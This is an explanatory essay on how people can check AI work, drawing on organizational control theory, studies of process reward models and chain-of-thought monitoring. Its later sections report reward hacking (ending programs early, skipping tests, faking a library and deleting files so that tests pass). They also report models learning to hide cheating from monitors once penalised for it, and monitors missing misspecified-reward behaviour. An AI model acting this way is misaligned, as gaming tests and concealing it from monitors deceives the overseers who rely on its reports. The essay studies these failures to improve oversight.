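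Noise is the chance that good work turns out badly or bad work turns out well. Suppose a sound forecasting method answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a careless one answers 60% correctly. If a supervisor thinks she is equally likely to have either method, one correct forecast should make her only about 54% confident that she has the sound one. She would need about 240 independent forecasts to tell the methods apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction. Someone forecasting daily sales might collect that many in a year or so, but a ministry that makes a single ten-year forecast will not.

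She can measure fewer results when each one is expensive to measure. Ouchi points out that a purchasing manager can sample delivered goods to see whether a supplier has met its contract, while a warehouse manager has no comparably inexpensive way to determine performance. He adds that when people work in teams, a superior must judge who contributed what. A model can pose a similar problem even when it works alone. A bad result after two thousand steps shows that something went wrong, but finding the step responsible may take far more work than noticing the failure.

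The supervisor should also ask whether the fault would show up in the result she measures. If a model edits the tests so that they pass, the measured result improves, although the same tests might catch honest mistakes very well. She should therefore rate output measurability, like analyzability, separately for each fault.

### Five tasks rated for each fault

The table below applies these questions to five tasks, for a supervisor who is an experienced practitioner in the field, can see the trace and a record of the model's actions, and has to decide within a month. "Steps" means she could recognise the fault by checking the steps, as in Ouchi's can plant. "Result" means she could recognise it from the result, as in the boutique. "Both" means she could recognise it either way, as in the Apollo program, and "Neither" means she could not recognise it either way, as in the research laboratory.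 Each cell includes an example of the fault.

| Task | Misconduct | Error | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculation for a small business | Both: inventing an expense | Both: applying the wrong rate | Neither: claiming a doubtful deduction |
| Claims procedure whose results surface years later | Steps: skipping a required medical report | Steps: applying the wrong clause of the policy | Neither: contesting a claim it should have settled |
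| Machine-checked proof of an open problem | Both: adding a forbidden assumption | Result: making an invalid inference | Result, if a proof arrives: pursuing a poor approach |
| Ten-year policy forecast | Steps: inventing a source | Steps, for some parts: misreading a statistic | Neither: giving one trend too much weight |
| Moving a billing system to new software | Steps: editing the tests | Both, part by part: miscalculating a discount | Neither: choosing a design that is hard to maintain |

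These ratings are reasoned from Ouchi's two conditions, and a practitioner may dispute some of them. The tax calculation is the most straightforward, because an accountant can check each step or ignore the steps and recompute the total. But if the law on the doubtful deduction is unsettled, the model's choice is properly tested only if the tax authority investigates, which may happen years later or never.

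For the insurance claim, the rating for errors depends on the procedure being good. An insurer that has compared its manual with twenty years of settled claims has reason to believe it is. If the insurer wrote the manual last month, someone reading the model's reasoning can establish only that the model followed the manual. The insurer would then have a sound check for misconduct but very little evidence about errors, like the call centre with its script.

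Nobody knows in advance which steps will lead to a proof of an open problem. A reader looking for errors in the model's reasoning trace would mostly find dead ends, which are a normal part of the search. A computer program can check every inference in the finished proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. If the model finds no proof, the supervisor can't tell whether it chose a poor approach or the problem was too hard for any approach it could have tried.

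A supervisor is most likely to fool herself when checking the policy forecast. She can verify the sources, redo the arithmetic and perhaps find several mistakes. After correcting them, she may feel that she has checked the forecast, but "sources and calculations checked" would be a more accurate label. The forecast's value depends mainly on how the model weighed one trend against another, and nobody can mark that right or wrong for ten years. Even then, a single result would be weak evidence.

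The billing job is too large for one rating, so the supervisor has to split it, perhaps into transferring customer records, recalculating invoices and switching over to the new system. To check the invoices, she could run last year's data through both systems and investigate every difference. She should keep splitting until she can place each check in one cell without averaging over easy and hard parts.

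Splitting a job creates new faults. One part of the new system may store prices before tax while another treats them as including tax, and each may pass its own tests. The connections between parts therefore need separate checks. Where to split the job is partly a matter of judgement, so a supervisor who leaves that choice to the model should check it too.

A monitor can check for misconduct from the steps in all five tasks, provided the rules are specific and the trace or action record shows the breach. The rating for errors varies much more between tasks, so classifying the task is most informative for errors.

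### Whose rating it is and how long it lasts

The ratings depend on the supervisor. The small business owner may be unable to judge any step of the tax calculation or recompute the total, and a letter from the tax authority could take more than a year to arrive. For her, the error check moves from "Both" to "Neither", though the model's work is the same. If she hires an accountant, it moves back to "Both". Kirsch found a related pattern in software projects, where the use of behaviour control varied with the sponsor's own knowledge.

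Brown and Paz-Aparicio point out that even if complexity is a feature of the task itself, a person's rating of it depends on their perception, experience and knowledge. An expert may therefore rate a check as easy and hand it to a junior colleague who can't do it. The rating should reflect how hard the check is on a busy day for the person who will read the traces.

Ratings also go out of date. In Ouchi's purchasing department, competitive bids gave the manager a good standard for most items. But only one or two companies could make some specialised parts, so those contracts needed more detailed evaluation and closer surveillance of the buyer. If three suppliers of an ordinary part merged, buying that part would need the same scrutiny, even if the buyer's job description stayed the same.

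With models, the changes can make checking easier or harder. A new simulator or test suite can provide a standard where there was none. A more capable model can start using methods that the people reading its reasoning never learned, so a check that worked on last year's traces fails on this year's.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long it takes to build and how long it takes to check. A supervisor could record both times for a single task. If the model produces three times as much work and the number of readers stays the same, each trace gets a third of the attention. It makes sense to date every rating and redo it when the model, the reader, the rules or the available methods change.

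### Whether a theory of employees fits models

One objection is that Ouchi was writing about how to secure cooperation among people whose goals only partly agree. Much of his article concerns pay, commitment, resentment and the authority of superiors, but a model isn't paid and doesn't resent its superiors. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls groups of AI agents only a "partial organizational analogue". Human organizations rest on things like motivation, identity, trust and socialization, while agents depend on what the paper calls context architecture, so an agent reviews another's work because a role, prompt, tool permission or validation rule causes it to. The paper adds that a committee of agents does not create legitimacy by deliberating.

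This is a good reason to distrust some uses of the theory. Its success with employees isn't enough to support a claim that a model will work harder under a particular manager. *Workerville* suggests a way to investigate such claims, which is to vary the organizational conditions while holding the model, the task and the rest of the context fixed, and see whether behaviour changes. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) also favours being selective about which organizational principles to apply, as its title suggests.

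The objection applies less to the four-cell table than to the rest of the theory, because the table's two conditions are what people know about the work and what they can measure, and neither depends on whether the worker has feelings. In Ouchi's example of a can plant, the supervisor watches machines as well as employees.

Some habits that work with employees need to change. A manager who sees a new engineer get a difficult calculation right can reasonably assume the engineer can handle easy ones. Barres and colleagues mention research describing a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI performance is uneven across tasks. A supervisor who checks only the hardest steps of a trace may therefore miss a mistake in an easy one.

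The biggest difference is in the cell where neither the steps nor the result can be judged. Ouchi argues that people who cooperate must be able to either trust each other or monitor each other closely, and his research laboratory could rely on its scientists' shared values. Developers try to train good values into models too, but their methods are imperfect, and an ordinary customer has few ways to judge how well they worked. A water company that asks a model about a merger therefore has less basis for trust than the director of Ouchi's laboratory, even though it can read far more of the reasoning.

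## Grading steps where correct reasoning is known

School mathematics is nearly the opposite of the merger question. Any competent reader can mark each line of a solution right or wrong, and anyone with the answer key can mark the result, so the task belongs with the Apollo program in Ouchi's table. Most research on grading a model's reasoning has used mathematics, and if such grading works anywhere, it should work here.

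### How a process reward model works

Developers can't pay a mathematician to grade every line that a model writes during training, so they train a second model, called a process reward model, to do it. They first have a model write many solutions to a set of problems and split each solution into steps, usually one per line. People or software then label each step right or wrong. The process reward model is trained on these labels to estimate the probability that the latest step in a partial solution is correct. The main alternative, an outcome reward model, is trained only on whether each final answer was right.

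Developers use the scores to rank a model's answers or to train the model. To rank answers, they have the model write perhaps a hundred solutions to a new problem. They then multiply the step scores within each solution and keep the solution with the highest product. To train the model, they reward it after each step according to the score. Unlike ranking, training changes the model and may teach it to write steps that the scorer overrates.

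Suppose a pump uses 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity for every hour it runs, it runs for 2 hours a night, and electricity costs 30p per kWh. Asked what the pump costs to run for 5 nights, a model writes:

1. The pump runs for 2 hours a night and uses 2 kWh an hour.
2. So it uses 2 + 2 = 4 kWh a night.
3. Over 5 nights it uses 4 × 5 = 20 kWh.
4. At 30p per kWh, that costs £6.

The answer is correct, but the second step is wrong. The model added two figures it should have multiplied, and got the right number only because both were 2. If the pump had run for 3 hours a night, the same reasoning would have produced a bill of £7.50 instead of £9.

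Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks. A good process reward model might score the four steps 0.98, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, which multiply to about 0.08. A solution that multiplied in the second step might score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.97, for a product of about 0.89, and would rank first.

### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One version of the model learned to imitate human-written solutions line by line, which they count as process supervision. Another wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer.

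The researchers measured how often each version got the final answer wrong. They also measured trace error, how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. In every case the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | How they chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
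| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training looked about equally good from the answers alone. In one solution, the answers-only model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks.

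The trace error rates are rough estimates from 200 solutions per model. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both human raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. For the 11.4% figure, the range is 4.8% to 18%, so the ranges overlap. The pattern across the table is more convincing than any single pair of numbers. The amount of disagreement between raters about grade-school arithmetic is also a little worrying.

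The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that the result may not carry over to other subjects, because in mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

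In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model based on GPT-4, harder problems from a collection called MATH, and far more labels. They paid people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

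The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest version of the process reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of them, so human labels were especially informative. The researchers estimate that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as valuable.

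The process reward model then chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority vote. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote.

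This comparison is unfair because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, with their large process reward model labelling them instead of humans, and the models trained on step labels again did better. They argue that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a model learns little from being told that an attempt failed unless it is also told where. They think Uesato and colleagues found similar rates of wrong answers with both kinds of training because that study had far fewer step labels.

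*Let's Verify Step by Step* is strong evidence that step labels help a scorer find right answers. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the researchers graded the chosen solutions automatically by their final answers, so the faulty pump calculation would have counted as a success. The researchers also didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### Scoring a step by its chance of success

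Because human labels are expensive, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) grade steps without them in *Math-Shepherd*. They define the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, they have another model finish the solution from that step several times and compare the results with the answer key. A "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

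This method would mislabel the second step of the pump calculation. The addition is faulty, but the pump does use 4 kWh a night, so nearly every continuation from that step would reach £6 and the step would get a top label. Conversely, if a solution opens with a sound but unusual idea and the second model isn't good enough to complete the solution, every continuation fails and the idea gets a label of 0.

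The labels therefore measure how useful a step is to a particular model trying to reach a known answer, which often matches whether the step is correct. The Math-Shepherd researchers labelled 160 steps from grade-school math problems by hand, and the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four continuations per step. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, apparently because a model with more attempts is more likely to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

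Usefulness may be all a developer needs to produce more right answers. Training with these labels raised one small model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

Some researchers have tried to remove the difference by definition. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work never formally defined a correct step, and proposes that a step is correct if at least one solution with the right answer contains it. One of its axioms is that a solution with any incorrect step must end in a wrong answer. This simplifies the mathematics, but it also counts the mistaken use of 2 + 2 to work out the pump's consumption as correct, because the solution containing it reached the right answer.

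In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish a process reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. They argue that labels from continuations make a process reward model closer to a value model. More recent methods have made such labels easier to produce, but as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, an estimate made from continuations still depends on the final answer.

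### Finding the first wrong step

To find out whether a scorer can recognise bad reasoning, a supervisor should test that directly. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model, given a mathematics problem and a worked solution, can identify the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. Errors include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions or justifications. The test stops at the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. For example, in the pump calculation, 4 × 5 = 20 is correct arithmetic, but it relies on a figure that the model had no justification for using.

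The benchmark has 3,400 cases. Its score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves everything scores 0.

Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare sources of labels. A scorer trained on 860,000 examples labelled by continuations scored 40.1. One trained on the same examples labelled by a language model judge scored 46.5, and one trained on about 264,000 human-labelled examples from PRM800K scored 56.5. But when the scorers were used to pick the best of eight solutions, the one trained on continuation labels picked a solution with the right final answer 65.9% of the time, slightly more often than the one trained on human labels, at 64.9%. Anyone choosing a scorer by this second measure alone would have picked the one that was worst at finding mistakes.

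They also looked at solutions like the pump calculation, where the answer is right but a step is wrong. A process reward model trained with the Math-Shepherd method located the error in 13.9% of these cases on average, and one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues' own best model reached 58.1%. They trained it only on examples where the continuations and the language-model judge agreed on where the error was, which meant discarding about 60% of the data.

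Models also get worse at finding errors as the mathematics gets harder. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the solutions' 1,860 steps. The process reward model that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions. GPT-5, which the researchers only prompted to check the solutions, scored highest at 69.7.

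Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker checkers failed by marking almost every step correct. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 2.5. Its published results imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones. This is ritual supervision, because its verdict was nearly the same whether or not the work was sound, even though a correct standard existed for every step and the experts could apply it.

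These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, but good labels still seem to matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low ProcessBench scores for a scorer trained on automatically guessed step labels, and the best result in its comparison came from a model with large-scale step supervision. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from a program that checks formal proofs to train a scorer that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Such labels measure correctness without a human grader, but only where someone can translate the steps into a formal language.

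### Why some developers stopped grading steps

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, one of the first openly available reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and people can't label enough.
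- A model trained against a learned scorer finds ways to exploit it, and retraining the scorer takes further resources.

DeepSeek knew the technique well, since two of R1's core contributors, Zhihong Shao and Peiyi Wang, had also worked on Math-Shepherd. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check final results. The developers add that their failure with process reward models doesn't show that such models can't work.

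These reasons have different implications for a supervisor. The difficulty of judging a step is another case of the analyzability problem, and it is much smaller in algebra than in writing. A model can exploit the scorer even in algebra, because the score is a model's guess about correctness. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is a learned verifier and can be gamed in ways that a fixed check of each step can't. The paper also notes that the correctness of a single action by an AI agent is often unclear, so developers have to estimate it from eventual results. In doing so, they go back to measuring usefulness.

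*SophiaVL-R1* (2025) describes how a model rewarded for each good step might exploit the reward by repeating valid steps or adding empty ones without getting any closer to an answer. The paper's method scores the reasoning as a whole instead. This avoids rewarding each step separately, but it gives up the main benefit of process supervision, which is knowing where the mistake is.

### When final results are enough

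A developer may be able to recover most of the information in step labels from results alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study this mathematically in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* In their set-up, each of a solution's H steps earns a reward. Process data include every reward, while outcome data include only their sum. A developer with only the totals can search for the step rewards that fit them best, much as a shopper could work out the price of milk from many receipts that list the items but show only the total price.

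The developer wants to use these estimates to predict how well a new way of solving problems would score. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in this prediction is at most a constant times

√(H³ × C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here n is the number of solutions in the data and |R| is the number of reward rules the developer considers. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new method takes a given step in a given situation and how often the solutions in the data did.

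If solutions become twice as long and nothing else changes, this guarantee requires eight times as much data, which is a substantial but manageable increase. Older analyses compared whole solutions instead of single steps, and the coverage figure they depend on can be exponentially larger. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision performs worse in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithms and not a lack of information in the results.

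The theorem assumes good coverage. If the new method uses steps that rarely appear in the data, C becomes enormous and the guarantee is worthless. The theorem also assumes that the outcome adds up everything the supervisor cares about. If she grades the pump solution only by the bill, the faulty addition does not lower the grade. Results from many problems with different numbers would show that adding is a bad method, which may be enough for a developer training a model but would not help someone who has to approve this one solution.

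Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward, while raw success rates can lead to worse results. The advantage function measures how much better a step is than what the model would do on average at that point. If a model already has a 95% chance of reaching the right answer and writes a line that contributes nothing, a score based on the chance of success would give that line 0.95, while the advantage function would give it about 0. But the advantage function still measures usefulness, so it would not penalize the faulty addition.

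All of this requires results to learn from. In 2022 the research organization Ought argued for supervising process largely because many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, don't provide such results. The theorem doesn't apply to those tasks, and we can learn little about them from the experiments because they all used problems with known answers. Math-Shepherd can't label a step without an answer key, and even the human labellers in Lightman and colleagues' study could see the final answers.

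The evidence for process supervision therefore comes mostly from tasks where outcome supervision is also possible, although process supervision is needed most where outcome supervision isn't. The insurance claims procedure is a promising intermediate case, because an insurer with a well-tested manual can grade a model's steps without waiting years for the results.

### A trace as an argument and a trace as a record

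Suppose a model had seen the pump problem before, took the answer, £6, from memory, and then wrote out a correct calculation. The calculation would be a false account of how the model got the answer, but it would still be a good reason to believe that the bill is £6.

A supervisor can read a trace as a record of what the model did to reach its answer, or as an argument for accepting that answer. *Process Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists three requirements for relying on a trace as a record. The written reasoning must be what led to the conclusion, include every critical step, and contain no hidden messages. The first requirement is the core of faithfulness, and all three are hard to verify from the text alone.

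An argument has to meet a different standard, which the supervisor can apply to the text itself. If she can check every step and the conclusion follows from them, it doesn't matter how the model reached it. Uesato and colleagues warn that a written trace doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens inside the neural network, but they note that people can still supervise the written steps.

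People often rely on arguments in this way. Ought's example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no series of similar telescopes to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. They didn't need to know whether the designer had arrived at that plan by careful deduction.

Missing steps are also less dangerous in a mathematical argument than in a record, because a competent reader can see that the next line doesn't follow. A record with a gap can look complete, since the reader has no way to see what the model left out. Pandit and colleagues' graders gave no credit for a claim that rested on something the model hadn't justified.

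### Where the protection ends

The protection depends on somebody checking the steps. A process reward model only estimates whether they are right, so a high score from one is weaker evidence than a check by a person or program that applies the rules of arithmetic. The score is even weaker evidence if the model that wrote the steps was trained against that same reward model.

Checking also has to cover the premises, because sound reasoning from a premise doesn't help a reader who can't judge whether the premise is true. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an AI checker on 21 research-level proofs that experts had classified as valid or invalid. The checker confirmed all but three of the valid proofs. The invalid proofs it accepted presented false mathematical claims in a rigorous-looking form, and it didn't recognize those claims as false.

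Sound reasoning can also answer the wrong question. After the water company's model dropped the hill district, every later step might have been correct for a network without that district. A reader who checked only whether each line followed from the one before could miss the problem. She would have to compare the finished schedule with the full list of requirements, which has to come from the company. *Process Oversight* describes a broader version of this problem, where a plan has harmful side effects that the model's reasoning never covered. The trace then contains no bad step to mark, and the overseer has to foresee the harm unaided.

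Outside mathematics, a conclusion seldom follows strictly from the steps, so unlike a valid proof, it can be undone by a further fact. For example, a model recommending a merger with the neighbouring water company could list ten true advantages and leave out that company's debts. A reader could confirm all ten and still accept a bad recommendation. She also needs to know what the model left out, and perhaps why, so even if she treats the trace as an argument, she still has to ask how well it records the model's reasoning.

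A correct argument supports its conclusion but doesn't show how the model reached it. If a model copied an answer from a file it had no permission to open and then wrote a flawless derivation, a mathematician could approve every line and be right to accept the result. Someone would have to read the trace, or the log of the model's actions, as a record of what the model did to discover the breach.

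## Catching misconduct without knowing the right answer

A reader who knew no mathematics could have caught that breach if the model had written that it was opening a file of solutions and she knew the file was off limits. The water manager could have caught a faked pressure check in the same way.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can be useful even when nobody knows what correct reasoning looks like, provided that the model writes down its plans for misconduct and the monitor recognises them. Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2025 that both can happen, at least in software tasks.

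### Watching a model cheat on coding tasks

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results behind OpenAI's post on detecting misbehavior. The researchers monitored a reasoning model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, while the company was still training it. The model had to add features to existing code, and its reward depended on unit tests, which are short programs that each check one part of the code. A trick that made the tests pass therefore earned as much reward as a real solution.

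The model found two tricks that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. In one trace, the model wrote that the real feature would be hard to write, then added, "This is unnatural but tests might pass." Training rewarded the tricks, so they spread quickly until the researchers fixed the bugs that allowed them.

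The monitor was GPT-4o, a chat model with no special training for monitoring. The researchers gave it the task and a record of the model's work, and asked whether the model had edited the tests to avoid doing the work, skipped the tests or made them pass without the required feature, or written expected answers directly into the code. They also told it that cheating was never acceptable, however hard the task. Only one of the monitor's two versions saw the model's reasoning trace.

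Both tricks left recognisable text in the code. Once the researchers knew about the tricks, they could find the cases with a simple text search and count how many each monitor had caught.

| What the monitor read | Ending the program early | Skipping the tests | Both tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Adding the trace cut the share of missed cheating from 40% to 5% without many more false alarms. With the trace, 77% of the flags matched one of the two tricks, compared with 81% without it. Both figures probably understate the monitors' accuracy, because some of the remaining flags were for other kinds of cheating.

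The text search was more reliable than either monitor, but writing it required knowing the tricks. GPT-4o needed only a general description of cheating, and it also caught rarer cases that nobody had anticipated. In one, the model being monitored recovered a reference solution that someone had left in the task by mistake. In another, it built a fake version of a data-analysis library and deleted or replaced 19 other files until the tests passed.

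The monitor saved Baker and colleagues little time on the two common tricks. They noticed one as soon as the monitor did and think they would have found the other soon afterwards. The monitor was probably more useful for the rare cases, but nobody knows how many of those it missed. The researchers say they haven't found many missed cases, but call this evidence anecdotal.

### Why a weaker model could do it

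GPT-4o was much worse at programming than the model it was monitoring, but it could still detect cheating because it had a specified rule to check against, even without a specified solution. Similarly, the purchasing manager in Ouchi's study could forbid gifts from suppliers without knowing the right price of every part.

The trace probably helped because the monitor could read the model's reasons instead of inferring them from the code. A line that ends a program early can be ordinary code, so a monitor that sees only the line has to work out what it does in that program and whether the task called for it. If the model has just written that the feature is too hard and that exiting would satisfy the tests, the monitor needs much less programming skill to recognize the misconduct.

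Baker and colleagues also describe two cases that the monitor failed to flag. Both fit this explanation, because the monitor detected the breach and then misjudged the work itself. In one, it detected the early exit, but the model had also written some correct code, and the monitor rated all of the work as correct. In the other, it detected the skipped tests but classed the features they covered as optional. The researchers suggest giving the monitor stricter instructions, or having it read the work several times and taking a majority vote.

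The monitor still needs some competence. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model with the same instructions and the same access to the trace, caught only 12% of the cheating. It often gave no verdict, so Baker and colleagues suspect that it had trouble with long instructions and not necessarily with the code. A supervisor who wants to use a cheaper monitor should test it first.

### Where this kind of monitoring stops

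Like any check for misconduct, this one needs a specific rule. Baker and colleagues also built a monitor for signs that the model knew it was in training. It flagged a few hundred samples, mostly by mistake. The first version flagged phrases such as "As ChatGPT, I need to", although the model's instructions commonly identified it as ChatGPT. The researchers had to write a page of criteria and exceptions to define self-awareness, whereas a few lines had been enough to define cheating on tests.

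Some misconduct also consists of passing off bad work as good, and a monitor can't recognise it without knowing something about the work. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports testing part of its training monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. The monitoring detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. It was unreliable on these:

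- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.
- The model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check.
- The model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitoring classed as wasted effort.
- The model did something that its instructions had described as permissible.

The monitor can catch these hacks only as well as it can detect errors. It would have to recognize that the confident answer was wrong, or determine what the whole task involved to see that it was only half finished.

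The breach also has to appear in the trace. Baker and colleagues found their monitors less effective against simple hacks, such as formatting or phrases that an automated grader overrates. A model can pick up such a habit in training without reasoning about it, leaving little evidence of it in the trace.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would find only misconduct, not honest error or poor judgement. Suppose that 1,000 pieces of code include 50 that cheat and another 200 with honest bugs. A monitor that catches 95% of the cheating would remove about 48 pieces. If it raised no false alarms, about 21% of the remaining code would still be faulty, down from 25%, so passing the monitor would not mean that the code was correct.

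### Making the verdict part of the reward

A monitor that catches 95% of cheating could also be used in training, by penalizing the model whenever the monitor raises a flag. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They gave it coding tasks in which it could edit the tests, but instructed it not to. When its code passed, they restored the original tests, ran them again, and counted the attempt as cheating if any failed. This gave them a measure of cheating that didn't depend on the trace.

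OpenAI first trained the model without a penalty. It cheated increasingly during training, and wrote about it so openly that by halfway through, a GPT-4o monitor reading only the trace caught almost every case. In a second run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag cheating. OpenAI's post reported that this model cheated less, but that the monitor missed nearly all the remaining cheating. In a typical case, the trace discussed a few sensible ways to fix the code, and then the model changed a test instead.

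A model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. The reward is the same either way, so training strengthens whichever is easier to learn. The supervisor sees fewer flags in both cases. Without the penalty, she would at least have known that the model was dishonest.

The supervisor could instead use the monitor as a filter, rejecting flagged work without training on the verdict. Baker and colleagues simulated this by letting each model try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early in training, the penalized model produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalized model, with no more cheating among its accepted solutions. After about a quarter of the training, accepted cheating rose quickly for the penalized model but stayed low for the unpenalized model. Midway through training, however, the unpenalized model often used all 32 attempts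 without producing a solution the monitor accepted. The supervisor would at least see this failure and could respond to it, but she wouldn't know about cheating that the monitor had missed.

A developer could in principle use the penalty and stop before the model learned to hide its cheating. The researchers knew where that point was because they had designed the tasks to reveal cheating. On other tasks, a developer would usually have no such measure and would have to guess when to stop.

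The experiment makes concealment look easier than it may be in practice, because the monitor saw no actions and editing a test takes little planning. Baker and colleagues think that a model would find it harder to carry out a complicated hack without reasoning about it in the trace, though they expect more capable models to get better at this. They recommend that developers consider accepting slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep the traces informative, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax".

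### When the reward is wrong

Leaving the monitor out of training doesn't guarantee an informative reasoning trace. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked the model to score pairs of responses that people had liked equally, but rewarded it for preferring Gemini's responses to Claude's. A coding task asked for correct programs but rewarded those that passed only some of the tests.

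The models learned what the reward favoured, doing the wrong thing 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward. A monitor that read the instructions and the trace, but not the output, flagged only 18% of these cases. On the first task, the traces mostly discussed how to stay within the word limit, but the answers could be three times too long. Yan and Hewitt think a model reasons mainly about what its prompt mentions, while training separately changes what it produces.

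A more capable monitor did only slightly better overall, and no better on the scoring task, because the traces rarely mentioned which company had made the model. With coding, the monitor did best when the trace contained a draft program it could check against the problem. In those cases it was detecting bad code rather than a stated plan, so it needed some knowledge of programming.

A supervisor can easily catch a response with too many words without reading the reasoning trace, because anyone can count them. The preference for Gemini is harder to notice, since a single lopsided score looks like an opinion, but she could still find it by comparing average scores across many evenly matched pairs. In both tasks, she would have learned more from the results than from the reasoning.

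Yan and Hewitt also propose a repair. They show another model examples of outputs with high and low rewards and ask it to guess what the reward favours. They test several guesses by putting each into an untrained model's prompt, and keep the one that most increases that model's reward. They then repeat the training with this guess in half of the prompts, while teaching the model to produce the same reasoning without seeing the guess. The repaired models wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution", and the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. However, the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward.

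The repair made the bad behaviour visible but removed little of it. The average rate of bad behaviour fell only from 87% to 79%, mostly because of one model on one task. The guess may be more useful than the retrained model, because a developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini regardless of quality can fix the reward.

### Traces graded by accident

Companies that intend to keep traces out of the reward have sometimes failed. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against monitoring of their reasoning, but a technical error gave the software that calculates rewards access to the traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved office work, using a computer's graphical interface, and some science and engineering. The same error had affected two earlier models. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview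 reasons, but thinks it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping things out of its trace.

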